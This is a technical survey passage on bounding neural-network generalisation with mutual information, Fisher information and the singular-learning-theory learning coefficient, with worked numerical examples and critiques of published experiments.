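As before, e(w) is the expected loss on new data and ê(w) is the average training loss. The average on the left is over training sets and any randomness in training. The N examples must be independent draws from one distribution. For every fixed w, the loss on a random example must also be σ-sub-Gaussian, which means the average of exp(t × (loss − its mean)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t. Any loss between 0 and 1 meets this condition with σ = 1/2, and the bound is then √(I(w;S)/(2N)). With 10,000 examples and 200 nats of mutual information, the average gap is at most 0.1. At 2N nats the bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous, because the gap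 between two losses in this range can't exceed 1.

The proof compares the real pair (w, S) with a decoupled pair, in which w comes from training on a different, independent sample. For the decoupled pair, the average loss on S equals the expected loss on new data, so there is no gap. The KL divergence from the real pair's distribution to the decoupled one is I(w;S) by definition. The change-of-distribution step from the PAC-Bayes proof then gives, for any t > 0,

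t × (average gap) ≤ I(w;S) + t²σ²/(2N)

Dividing by t and choosing the best t gives the square root.

This guarantee holds only on average, and a high-probability version needs far more data. If the weights contain 4 nats of information about the sample and the loss lies between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an average gap of at most 0.1 requires 200 examples. To keep the gap below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires about 16,700, because it divides the information by the failure probability. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm.

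*A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2023) points out that mutual information is infinite whenever training is deterministic and both the data and the weights vary continuously. On a computer the weights have finite precision, so I(w;S) is at most the number of bits that store them, but this limit is usually too large to be useful. Ten million weights of 32 bits each could hold 222 million nats, while with 50,000 training examples the bound is vacuous unless the information is below 100,000 nats. Adding noise to the weights makes the information finite and usually much smaller.

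### The best possible prior

Write Q_S for the distribution of the noisy weights after training on S, and Q̄ for the average of Q_S over training sets. For any prior P that does not depend on the sample,

average of KL(Q_S || P) = I(w;S) + KL(Q̄ || P)

This follows from splitting ln(Q_S/P) into ln(Q_S/Q̄) + ln(Q̄/P) and averaging both parts. The first average is the mutual information and the second is KL(Q̄ || P), which is never negative. The best prior is therefore Q̄, and any other fixed prior, including the Gaussian priors behind the Fisher terms of the previous two sections, makes KL(Q_S || P) larger on average. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, use the same identity to connect PAC-Bayes with mutual information.

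Computing Q̄ requires knowing the distribution of the data, so Xu and Raginsky replace I(w;S) with the KL divergence to a fixed prior when they design a learning algorithm. The algorithm draws its weights from the Gibbs distribution, which generalises the Bayesian posterior to any loss and any strength of penalty.

The excess KL(Q̄ || P) can be most of the average KL divergence. Suppose w is the sample mean of N draws from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/N. The sample mean varies between samples with variance 1/N, so Q̄ has variance 2/N. The mutual information is (1/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats for every N. With a standard Gaussian prior and N = 10,000, the average KL divergence is 4.6 nats. The other 4.3 nats are information about roughly where the true mean lies. New data come from the same Gaussian, so knowing its mean cannot cause overfitting, but a bound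 with this prior still includes those nats. They grow like (1/2) ln N.

### The Clarke-Barron expansion

In a classical Bayesian model, the Fisher matrix determines the mutual information almost completely when the sample is large. Suppose a true parameter θ with d components has a prior density p(θ), and the N examples are independent draws from the model with that θ. Then

I(θ;S) = (d/2) ln( N/(2πe) ) + H(θ) + (1/2) E ln det F(θ) + a remainder that goes to zero

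where H(θ) = −E ln p(θ) is the entropy of the prior. The result goes back to Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, who showed that the KL divergence from the true distribution of the sample to the Bayesian average grows as (d/2) log N plus a constant. Averaging that divergence over θ gives I(θ;S).

The expansion also applies to learned weights if the learner samples w from the posterior. The pair (w, S) then has the same joint distribution as (θ, S), so I(w;S) = I(θ;S).

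For 100 tosses of a coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1, the entropy term is zero and the Fisher term is exactly 1 nat. The formula gives 1.88 nats, and the exact value is 1.90.

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, fixed inputs and true weights drawn from N(0, s0² I), the mutual information is exactly I(w;S) = (1/2) Σ_i ln(1 + a_i), where a_i = N s0² f_i as before. This equals the average KL divergence from the Gaussian prior, because that prior is Q̄. With the five eigenvalues used earlier, it is 7.26 nats. The average KL divergence therefore exceeds the mutual information only when the Gaussian prior does not match how the weights really vary.

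The expansion averages over possible sources of data, whereas the Xu-Raginsky bound concerns one source. The two are related by

I(w;S) = I(w;θ) + I(w;S|θ)

The first term is information about the source, and the second is information about the random features of the particular sample. Only the second contributes to the gap. In a regular model with posterior sampling, the second term approaches (d/2) ln 2, so the logarithmic growth comes entirely from the first. The total still bounds the gap averaged over sources, but only loosely.

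The expansion has several conditions:

- The examples are independent given θ, and the model contains the true distribution.
- The number of parameters stays fixed while N grows.
- Different parameters give different distributions, and F is invertible.
- The likelihood and the prior density are smooth enough for the posterior to become Gaussian around the truth.

In *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) obtained a comparable result for dependent data whose distribution changes over time, so independence is not essential. Neural networks violate the middle two conditions more seriously. As in Rissanen's formula, zero eigenvalues make the result minus infinity, but mutual information cannot be negative.

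### An inequality for finite samples

For a single parameter there is an inequality that needs no large-sample limit. Górecki, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Bounded by Fisher Information*, proved that if θ lies between a and b, then

I(θ;S) ≤ ln( 1 + (1/2) ∫_a^b √(N F(θ)) dθ )

The prior can be any distribution on the interval, including a discrete one. Changing the parametrisation does not change the integral, because √F dθ is a length in the space of distributions. For the 100 coin tosses, the bound is 2.82 nats and the true value is 1.90 nats.

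Efroimovich's older inequality becomes exact for large samples but depends on how steeply the prior changes. For a uniform prior on an interval, the bound is infinite because the density jumps at the ends. *Pointwise mutual information bounded by stochastic Fisher information* (2026) extends the approach of Górecki and colleagues from averages to individual outcomes, but the pointwise version does depend on the parametrisation.

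### How far the weights move when the data change

Achille and colleagues derived an approximation for trained networks that takes into account how much the final weights depend on the data. Suppose k numbers describe the data set, and let J_S be the matrix of derivatives of the trained weights w* with respect to those numbers. With Gaussian noise of covariance βF^-1 around w*, the approximation is

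I(w;S) ≈ H(S) − (1/2) E ln[ (2πeβ)^k / det(J_S^T F J_S) ]

(The published formula has β in place of β^k, which is correct only for k = 1.) The matrix J_S^T F J_S measures how much the predictions change when a change in the data moves the weights. It is small if F is small, as at a flat minimum, or if J_S is small, as in stable training. A sharp minimum can therefore contain little information about the sample if training on slightly different data leads to almost the same weights.

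Achille and colleagues illustrate the idea with a convolutional network. They first trained it on the MNIST digits 2 to 9, then trained it to distinguish 0 from 1. They repeated the second stage with the same random seed but one training image replaced. The two runs ended close together relative to the curvature of the loss, which suggests that the network had not memorised the replaced image. The test used one image and a diagonal approximation of F on a single plane, so it shows how the quantity behaves but does not estimate the network's total information.

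The approximation assumes that the description of the data set is differentiable, that F is invertible, and that F changes much less than w* when the data change. It also assumes that the noisy weights almost determine which data set produced them. Weights that meet this last condition contain a great deal of information about their data set, whereas a good generalisation bound needs them to contain little. If k is larger than the number of weights, the determinant is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. This happens even for the average of two numbers, where k = 2 and there is one weight. The formula can therefore be useful only for data sets described by a few parameters, such as those of a generative model.

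### Four nats against several thousand

Achille and colleagues built a model with one weight to compare the two kinds of information directly. Each data set had N = 100 numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1, whose mean was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The model estimated that mean as φ(w), where φ was a fixed function that took the same value at several weights. The loss therefore had several equally good minima, and those near zero were sharper.

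They trained the weight with stochastic gradient descent on many data sets and estimated Q̄ from the final weights. They centred Gaussian noise with variance 1/F on each final weight. Smaller batches made training end further from the sharp regions, and both the log-determinant of F and the Shannon information fell. Training on all 100 examples at once, without batch noise, left the most information in the weight.

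The Shannon information was about 4 nats. With the best Gaussian prior in place of Q̄, the average cost was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. For a loss between 0 and 1, the Xu-Raginsky formula with N = 100 would give:

| Measure of information | Nats | Limit on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | about 4 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian cost | about 4,500 | 4.7, vacuous |

The experiment's squared error has no upper limit, so these figures only show what the difference in nats would mean.

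The larger value, 4,500 nats, is hard to explain. With one weight, the average KL divergence from the best Gaussian prior is half the difference between the log of the prior's variance and the mean log of the noise variance. A value of 4,500 nats would require a prior variance about e^9000 times the typical noise variance, which is not plausible for this model, and Achille and colleagues do not explain it. The smaller value is more believable. By the Clarke-Barron formula, 100 such draws contain roughly 1.6 nats of information about their mean, and a weight with several equivalent minima could well contain somewhat more about the sample. The experiment supports the claim that both quantities fall together as batches get smaller, but the thousandfold ratio needs an independent check.

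Achille and colleagues write that a bound based on the Fisher information is "likely vacuous", because it is usually much larger than the Shannon information. They rely instead on the bias of stochastic gradient descent towards low Fisher information, which they expect to lower the Shannon information as well. However, lowering an upper bound does not guarantee that the bounded quantity falls, so the argument depends on the approximation with J_S and on experiments like this one.

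### The PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, set out to estimate I(w;S) for ordinary networks and to penalise it during training. They assume that Q_S and Q̄ are both Gaussian, with proportional covariances. The KL divergence then depends on the sample only through a squared distance, and dropping the constants leaves

average of (w_S − w_0)^T Σ_0^-1 (w_S − w_0)

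Here w_S is the result of training on S, w_0 is the average of w_S over training sets, and Σ_0 is the covariance of w_S.

One could estimate Σ_0 by the bootstrap, which means resampling the training set many times with replacement and retraining each time. That is too expensive for a large network, so Wang and colleagues use influence functions instead. If example j counts ξ_j times instead of once, the trained weights move by approximately

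−(1/N) H^-1 Σ_j (ξ_j − 1) ∇ℓ_j

where ∇ℓ_j is the gradient of the loss on example j. In a bootstrap sample the counts ξ_j have mean 1 and variance close to 1. The covariance of the movement is therefore (1/N) H^-1 C H^-1, with C estimated from the training gradients. Treating H, C and F as equal reduces this to (1/N) F^-1.

Substituting the result into the squared distance, with Δ = w_S − w_0, gives the estimate

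N Δ^T F Δ ≈ (N/T) Σ_t (Δ^T g_t)²

where g_1, ..., g_T are loss gradients. Each term needs only one inner product, so nobody has to store F. By the KL expansion in the first section, Δ^T F Δ/2 is the KL divergence per example between the predictions at w_0 and at w_S. For a small Δ, the estimate is therefore twice the total change in the network's predictions over the training set, in nats.

The first experiments trained small networks on MNIST with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid units. In all four, the estimate rose quickly and then fell slowly, which Wang and colleagues interpret as fitting followed by compression. The pattern persisted in networks with one to four layers, and deeper networks passed through both phases faster. Earlier work had looked for the same two phases in the information that a network's activations contain about its inputs, and critics found a compression phase there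 only for saturating units such as tanh. The fall in Wang and colleagues' estimate may have a simpler explanation, because the gradients g_t shrink as the network fits its training labels, and this can lower the estimate even if the weights lose no information.

On MNIST, about 32 hidden units were almost enough to fit the training set, and adding more improved test accuracy. The norm of the weights kept growing with width, but the estimate fell along with the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, randomising more of the labels raised the estimate and lowered test accuracy. With entirely random labels, enlarging the training set lowered the estimate, because the network could no longer fit as many of the labels and the gap shrank.

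Varying the batch size gave a similar pattern, with the estimate and the gap both smallest at 16. This comparison is harder to interpret because the published algorithm uses gradients averaged over each batch. Near a minimum, averaging over B examples divides the squared projections by about B, even if the weights are the same.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reduced VGG image classifier with a penalty based on the estimate:

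| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 77.0% | 52.1% |
| With dropout | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| With the information penalty | 80.2% | 56.5% |

The method also adds Gaussian noise to every update, so some of the improvement may come from the noise and not from the penalty.

These results make the estimate a promising indicator of generalisation, but it cannot replace I(w;S) in the Xu-Raginsky bound. The most serious problem is that the formula, before any approximation, does not depend on the data or the training procedure. If w_0 and Σ_0 are the exact mean and covariance of the trained weights, the average squared distance always equals the number of weights. All differences in the estimate between networks of the same size must therefore come from the approximations. The exact quantity would also have risen with width,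 whereas the estimate fell.

Several of these approximations could push the estimate below the true information. Wang and colleagues take w_0 from a preliminary training run rather than an average over training sets, and they drop the terms they treat as constant. The influence-function step needs an invertible Hessian, which large networks lack. The published formula also replaces each final weight with the square root of its mean square over recent steps, which discards its sign, so a weight that stayed at −0.1 would count as having moved by 0.2. A valid bound would need proof that the estimate is at least as large as I(w;S).

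### Lower bounds on the error

Fisher information gives firmer results in the other direction, as a limit on how accurate any learner can be when its weights contain little information about the sample. *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) proves, under regularity conditions, that if the weights w are computed from the sample S and the score of S is σ-sub-Gaussian in every direction, then the trace of the Fisher information that w retains about the source is at most 2σ² I(w;S). For N draws from a Gaussian with variance 1, the sample's Fisher information about the mean is N, and σ² is also N. A noisy estimate of the mean that has 0.1 nats of mutual information with the sample can therefore retain at most 20 per cent of the sample's Fisher information, and with Gaussian noise it retains 18 per cent. By the Cramér-Rao bound, an unbiased estimate that retains at most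 20 per cent has a standard error at least 2.2 times that of the sample mean.

For prediction, Seroussi and Zeitouni (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Generalization Error of Nonlinear Learning Models*, bound the mean squared difference between a learner's prediction and the true noiseless output on a new input. This is an error, not a gap between test and training loss. If the learner's predictions are unbiased, then

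mean squared error ≥ (noise variance) × rank(F) / N

F here averages over the true distribution of inputs, so its rank can exceed the number of training examples. In a linear network the rank is at most the number of input units, regardless of depth. Seroussi and Zeitouni prove that in a large two-layer network even a weak nonlinearity raises the rank to nearly the number of weights. With 1,000 input units, 1,000 hidden units and 10,000 examples, an unbiased learner would have an error of about 100 times the noise variance. They conclude that successful learning in such networks has to be biased. A tiny eigenvalue adds as much to the rank as a large one, and a biased learner can avoid most of that error by not fitting the sloppy directions.

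The van Trees inequality covers biased learners too, provided that the true weights come from a known prior. It adds the prior's precision to the Fisher information. For a linear model with unit noise and the Gaussian prior used earlier, the bound on the prediction error is

Σ_i f_i / (N f_i + 1/s0²) = γ/N

where γ is MacKay's effective number of parameters. In the example with five eigenvalues, the lower limit falls from 4/10,000 for unbiased learners to about 2.5/10,000.

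Like Efroimovich's inequality, the basic van Trees bound fails for a uniform prior, where it gives a lower limit of zero. Górecki and colleagues obtain a usable limit from their bound on mutual information. For 100 draws from a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean uniform between −1 and 1, their bound implies that no estimate of the mean can have an average squared error below 0.0019. The sample mean's error is 0.01, so the limit is valid but too low by a factor of about five.

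For two-layer networks, Seroussi and Zeitouni apply the van Trees inequality to each layer separately and take the larger of the two bounds. They assume Gaussian inputs, Gaussian true weights, and layer sizes that grow in proportion to the number of examples. With linear units, the bound equals the best achievable error. With nonlinear units and twice as many input dimensions as examples, every learner's error is at least half the variance of the part of the target that is linear in the inputs, even when the labels are noiseless. They also compare the bounds with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and the results suggest that the bounds still hold when the true weights are uniform instead of Gaussian, a case the proof does not cover.

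## Rescaled weights, confident outputs and zero eigenvalues

The description lengths and bounds so far mostly treat a small Fisher matrix as a sign of a simple network. But F can also grow or shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network has learned. A model with only two weights shows two of the problems:

y = w1 w2 x + noise

The noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and x² averages to 1. The derivatives of the output with respect to w1 and w2 are w2 x and w1 x, so F has diagonal entries w2² and w1² and off-diagonal entries w1 w2. One eigenvalue is w1² + w2², which is also the trace, and the other is zero.

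### Rescaling the weights

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so they give the same prediction for every input. But the trace of F is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to argue against explaining generalisation by the flatness of minima. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights restores the original function. Rescaling by a large enough factor can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can raise at least r − n eigenvalues above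 that number at once.

Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined it as the size of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. In ReLU networks that region has infinite volume at every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this definition. In the two-weight model, the region where the product of the weights lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a strip along a hyperbola, and it narrows too slowly to have a finite area. Another measure is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At (0.1, 10), a move of 0.1 can set the first weight to zero, which makes the model predict zero for every input.

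Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to Hinton and van Camp's description-length argument, because flatness depends on the coordinates and KL divergence does not. With N = 10,000 and s0 = 1, the Gaussian formula gives a KL divergence of 5.5 nats at (1, 1) and 56.4 nats at (10, 0.1), mostly because the squared weights are larger there. Rescaling undermines rankings of networks by trace or largest eigenvalue, but a PAC-Bayes bound is valid with either KL value. Since Q can be any distribution, one can also rescale the weights to (1, 1) first and use the lower value.

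Jia and Su reply that the problem rarely arises in practice, because small initial weights and weight decay keep training away from lopsided solutions such as (10, 0.1). They add that normalisation layers, which standardise the inputs to the activation functions, break the symmetry between neighbouring layers. The two-weight model supports their point about small weights. For a fixed product, w1² + w2² is smallest when the weights are equal in size, so weight decay favours the balanced pair, which also has the smallest trace. Even without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w1² − w2² constant, so weights that start near zero end up nearly balanced.

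Normalisation is a weaker defence because it introduces its own symmetry. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as s v/|v|, with a scale s and a direction v, so the length of v has no effect on the function. Doubling v divides the corresponding diagonal entries of F by four. Dinh and colleagues conclude that every minimum is then equivalent to both an arbitrarily sharp one and an arbitrarily flat one, and they expect batch normalisation to behave similarly. Weight decay does not solve this problem, because it keeps shrinking v and so makes F larger. Another solution is to combine F with the weights, as the Fisher-Rao norm does.

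Even apart from rescaling, flat models do not always generalise well. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that whether flatness implies good generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the data and the architecture. In some cases it provably does. In others, some of the flattest models generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail too. In a third set of cases, some of the flattest models generalise badly but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so something other than flatness must lead them to those models.

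### Confident outputs

For a two-class classifier, F contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant greater than 1 increases the magnitude of the logits (the outputs before conversion to probabilities) but leaves every decision the same.

Suppose a classifier labels all its training images correctly and 5 per cent of new images incorrectly, with logits of the same size for every image. The table shows the effect of increasing that size. Its second column is the factor p(1 − p), which sets the size of F for the last layer. In earlier layers, F shrinks more slowly because the derivatives of the output grow with the logits.

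| Size of the logits | F, last layer | F, earlier layers (relative to the first row's derivatives) | Gap in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.4 |

The gap in error rate is 5 percentage points in every row, but the gap in cross-entropy quadruples because the classifier also becomes more confident about its mistakes. The last row has the smallest F and the largest cross-entropy gap, so a small F is not a sign of good generalisation here.

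The full KL divergence is harder to lower artificially than F alone, because it also includes the size of the weights. Suppose a model has one weight w and its logit is w or −w depending on the input, with N = 10,000 and s0 = 1. Raising w from 2 to 8 lowers the Fisher part of the divergence from 3.0 to 0.35 nats, but raises the weight-size part, w²/2, from 2 to 32 nats.

Confident outputs also make it unclear where to evaluate F. Jia and Su point out that with ordinary labels, which give all the probability to one class, a network that classifies every training example correctly cannot be at a minimum, because larger logits would always lower the loss further. The value of F then depends on when training stopped. They assume label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. With two classes and a target of 0.95 for the correct one, the best logit is 2.9,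 and further training does not push it higher. They report that their measure works about as well without smoothing, though there is then no minimum at which to define it.

### Zero eigenvalues

In the two-weight model, the determinant of F is zero for every setting of the weights, so log det F is always minus infinity, and more data would not change this. A network whose weights outnumber its training examples also has zero eigenvalues, but enough new inputs would remove those. Jia and Su, whose measure needs a nonzero determinant, argue that skip connections prevent the zeros caused by dead, duplicate or linearly dependent units, but skip connections do not prevent the zeros caused by having too few examples.

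*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as regular if F is positive definite at the true weights, different weights give different distributions, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately Gaussian for large samples. A model that violates any of these conditions is singular, and classical formulas for the generalisation gap are no longer justified. Naganuma and colleagues argue that very wide networks effectively regain regularity if they stay close to their linear approximation throughout training (the neural tangent kernel regime). Even in this regime, F has zero eigenvalues if there are too few training examples.

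### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory handles the remaining cases by measuring volumes instead of curvature. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain the idea and adapt it to individual trained networks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

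The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model the set is a small ellipsoid, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The eigenvalues of F then affect only the constant c. In a singular model the set is larger and λ is usually smaller. If m = 1, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve an already small error.

For the two-weight model, suppose the true product is zero and the weights lie between −1 and 1. The expected excess loss is w1² w2²/2, which is below ε when |w1 w2| is below δ = √(2ε). The set of such weights looks like a cross along the two axes, and its area is

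V(ε) = 4δ (1 + log 1/δ)

Since δ is proportional to ε^(1/2), the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, whereas d/2 is 1. The logarithm makes the multiplicity m equal to 2. If the true product is 1, the best weights lie on a smooth hyperbola, and λ is still 1/2 but m is 1. Stronger degeneracy lowers λ further, to 1/4 for a loss of w1² w2⁴.

Watanabe proved that the free energy, which is minus the log of the evidence, grows as

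N L(w*) + λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a bounded term

For the two-weight model with a uniform prior on the square and N = 10,000, the complexity part is 2.7 nats, ignoring sampling noise. It is 8.8 nats for a regular model with two separate weights, unit Fisher eigenvalues and the same prior. A quadratic approximation to the two-weight model at the origin, its most degenerate point, gives 0 nats because every entry of F is zero there. Counting weights therefore overestimates the two-weight model's complexity, and the quadratic approximation underestimates it.

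The coefficient also determines the leading term of the test error in Bayesian learning, which is λ/N instead of d/(2N). This result applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, and Lau and colleagues say they do not know whether the link with generalisation holds for ordinary training.

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches small volumes by a limited factor, which affects c but not the exponent, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same coefficient. For the same reason, a positive constant factor such as p(1 − p) does not affect λ, provided the best logits are finite.

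The coefficient nevertheless depends on how the model represents its functions. Lau and colleagues describe a model that has one weight, w, and outputs w⁸ f1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f2(x), where f1 is the identity and f2 is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 for the identity and 1/16 for the lookup table, so the identity counts as more complex, although it is simpler by any ordinary standard. They accept a critic's point that a preference for low coefficients would not by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. One would also have to show that low coefficients correspond to simple functions in real architectures.

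The theory also assumes a fixed model, a growing sample, and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights. ReLU networks do not generally satisfy the last assumption. The theory further requires a limit on how much the log-likelihood ratio can vary. This condition holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether it is reasonable for real data.

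### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always terminates with the exact local coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables. For larger models, Lau and colleagues add noise to the trained weights w* and measure how much the loss rises. With N′ = N/log N, their estimate is

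λ̂ = N′ × [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

where L is the training loss and the average is over weights drawn with a probability density proportional to

exp( −N′ L(w) − |w − w*|²/(2s²) )

The second term keeps the samples near w*, and s sets how far from it they can move. Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w* and adds Gaussian noise.

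If the loss is exactly quadratic with curvatures f_i, each direction contributes

(1/2) × a_i/(1 + a_i), with a_i = N′ s² f_i

The estimate is then half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, computed with N′ examples instead of N, so small eigenvalues can look like zeros. In the earlier example with five eigenvalues, the true coefficient is 2, because each of the four nonzero eigenvalues counts for one half in the limit. With N = 10,000 and s = 1, the estimate would be 1.0. For a network whose eigenvalues span many powers of ten, the estimate reflects how many directions matter at the chosen resolution. This may be more useful than the limit, but it is a different quantity.

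Crossings like the one at the origin of the two-weight model also slow convergence. With perfect sampling from the square and a true product of zero, the estimate would be 0.38 for 10,000 examples and 0.42 for a million, against a true value of 0.5.

The local coefficient also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the coefficient, because the most degenerate point inside determines its value. For the loss w1² w2⁴, the coefficient is 1/2 in a small ball around (0, 1) and 1/4 in a ball large enough to reach the horizontal axis.

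Real samplers add their own errors. Lau and colleagues warn that steps that are too small keep the samples too close to w* and underestimate the coefficient, while ones that are too large overestimate it or make the calculation diverge. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that samples starting from a poor critical point could drop into a different state with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler for each experiment, including those on grokking, where a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. The step sizes ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003, so the absolute values of the estimates are hard to compare across experiments.

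### Measurements on networks

The best check of the estimates uses deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation function between them. Miki Aoyagi derived their exact coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of random linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and their estimates were close to the exact values across that range. The exact coefficients tended to fall with depth, even though deeper networks have more weights.

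For an MNIST classifier with 1.86 million weights, the estimate was about 1,000, compared with a d/2 of about 930,000. With those sampler settings, a direction needed a curvature of about 0.02 to make half of its full contribution. The estimate therefore indicates one or two thousand stiff directions at that resolution, similar to the effective dimension of 2,500 that Yang and colleagues found with the Hessian.

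On CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss was nearly zero in most runs. As with the trace of F, these comparisons do not separate the effect of the coefficient from other effects of the training settings.

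Lau and colleagues also tested invariance by rescaling two neighbouring layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant within its statistical error, but they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand for the known rescaling, because the steps would otherwise have had to be impractically small.

### Compressibility of language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the learning coefficient λ to description length. Its code first names a distribution from an agreed grid, then encodes the data with it. Distributions that occupy more of the weight space get shorter names. The best grid spacing is a KL divergence of order 1/N, and the weights within that distance of the true distribution have a volume of roughly N^−λ, so the name takes about λ log N nats. The proof requires independent examples,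 a model that contains the true distribution, and probabilities that never fall below some positive minimum.

A less formal argument applies to quantisation, which means rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. If the rounding cells must be no larger in volume than the region where the loss rises by less than ε, the number of bits needed per weight is about

(λ/d) log2(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At several checkpoints in each model's training, they found the smallest number of quantisation levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98.

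The impressive fit does not test the formula. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, is linear in λ. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm in the formula equals 1, and λ is at most d/2, so the leading term never exceeds half a bit per weight. The experiment therefore depends mainly on terms the formula leaves out. Both quantities also rise during training, so points from a single training run can line up even if neither quantity determines the other.

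Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the relation levelled off for the largest model late in training. The expected trend appeared when they added noise proportional to each weight, but was unclear when the noise had a fixed size. They attribute the unclear result to changes in the size of the weights during training.

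That explanation recalls the rescaling problem, which may also affect the estimates themselves at this scale. Urdshals and colleagues used N′ = 30 and s² = 1/300 because the theoretically justified setting was unstable. With those settings, the quadratic formula would give estimates of 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1) for the two-weight model, although the true coefficient is 0.5 at both points. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the settings and probably differ from the true values. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor.

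### Separating the null space

Another way to handle zero eigenvalues is to treat the null space of F (the directions with eigenvalue zero) separately from the directions that change the training predictions. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to explain why networks with weights drawn from the ordinary Laplace approximation often underfit the training data.

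The Laplace noise has the full prior variance along the null space. This is harmless in a linear model, because moving within the null space doesn't change the training predictions. In a neural network, the weights that give the same predictions lie on a curved surface, so a straight move along the null space leaves that surface and changes the predictions.

In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the null space is the line along which w1 rises as fast as w2 falls. A move of length r along it changes the product from 1 to 1 − r²/2. If s0 = 1, the average product over the Laplace noise is only about 0.5, and the loss rises by about 0.375 nats per example, or 3,750 nats for 10,000 examples. The quadratic approximation predicts a total rise of only 0.5 nats. At (10, 0.1) the hyperbola w1w2 = 1 is much straighter, so the null-space noise adds only about 1.5 nats in total. The approximation is therefore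 tolerable at (10, 0.1) but very poor at (1, 1), even though both points give the same function and (10, 0.1) is the sharper minimum.

This explains a puzzling success of the linearised Laplace approximation, which draws the same noisy weights but predicts with the network's linear approximation at w*. In that approximation, null-space noise does not change the training predictions. Roy and colleagues also found that ordinary Laplace underfits less when a network of fixed size is trained on more data, which shrinks the null space.

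The proposed method, Laplace diffusion, keeps the original network and changes the noise instead. It takes many small random steps, recomputes the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix after each one, and moves only in directions that change the training predictions. In the two-weight model, if a step along the stiff direction has variance proportional to 1/f, the variance of the resulting change in the product does not depend on f. Starting from (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) therefore leads to the same distribution of functions. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single large step.

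Roy and colleagues compared the methods on test accuracy, using a network of 44,000 weights for the first two data sets and one of 270,000 for CIFAR-10:

| Data set | Ordinary Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
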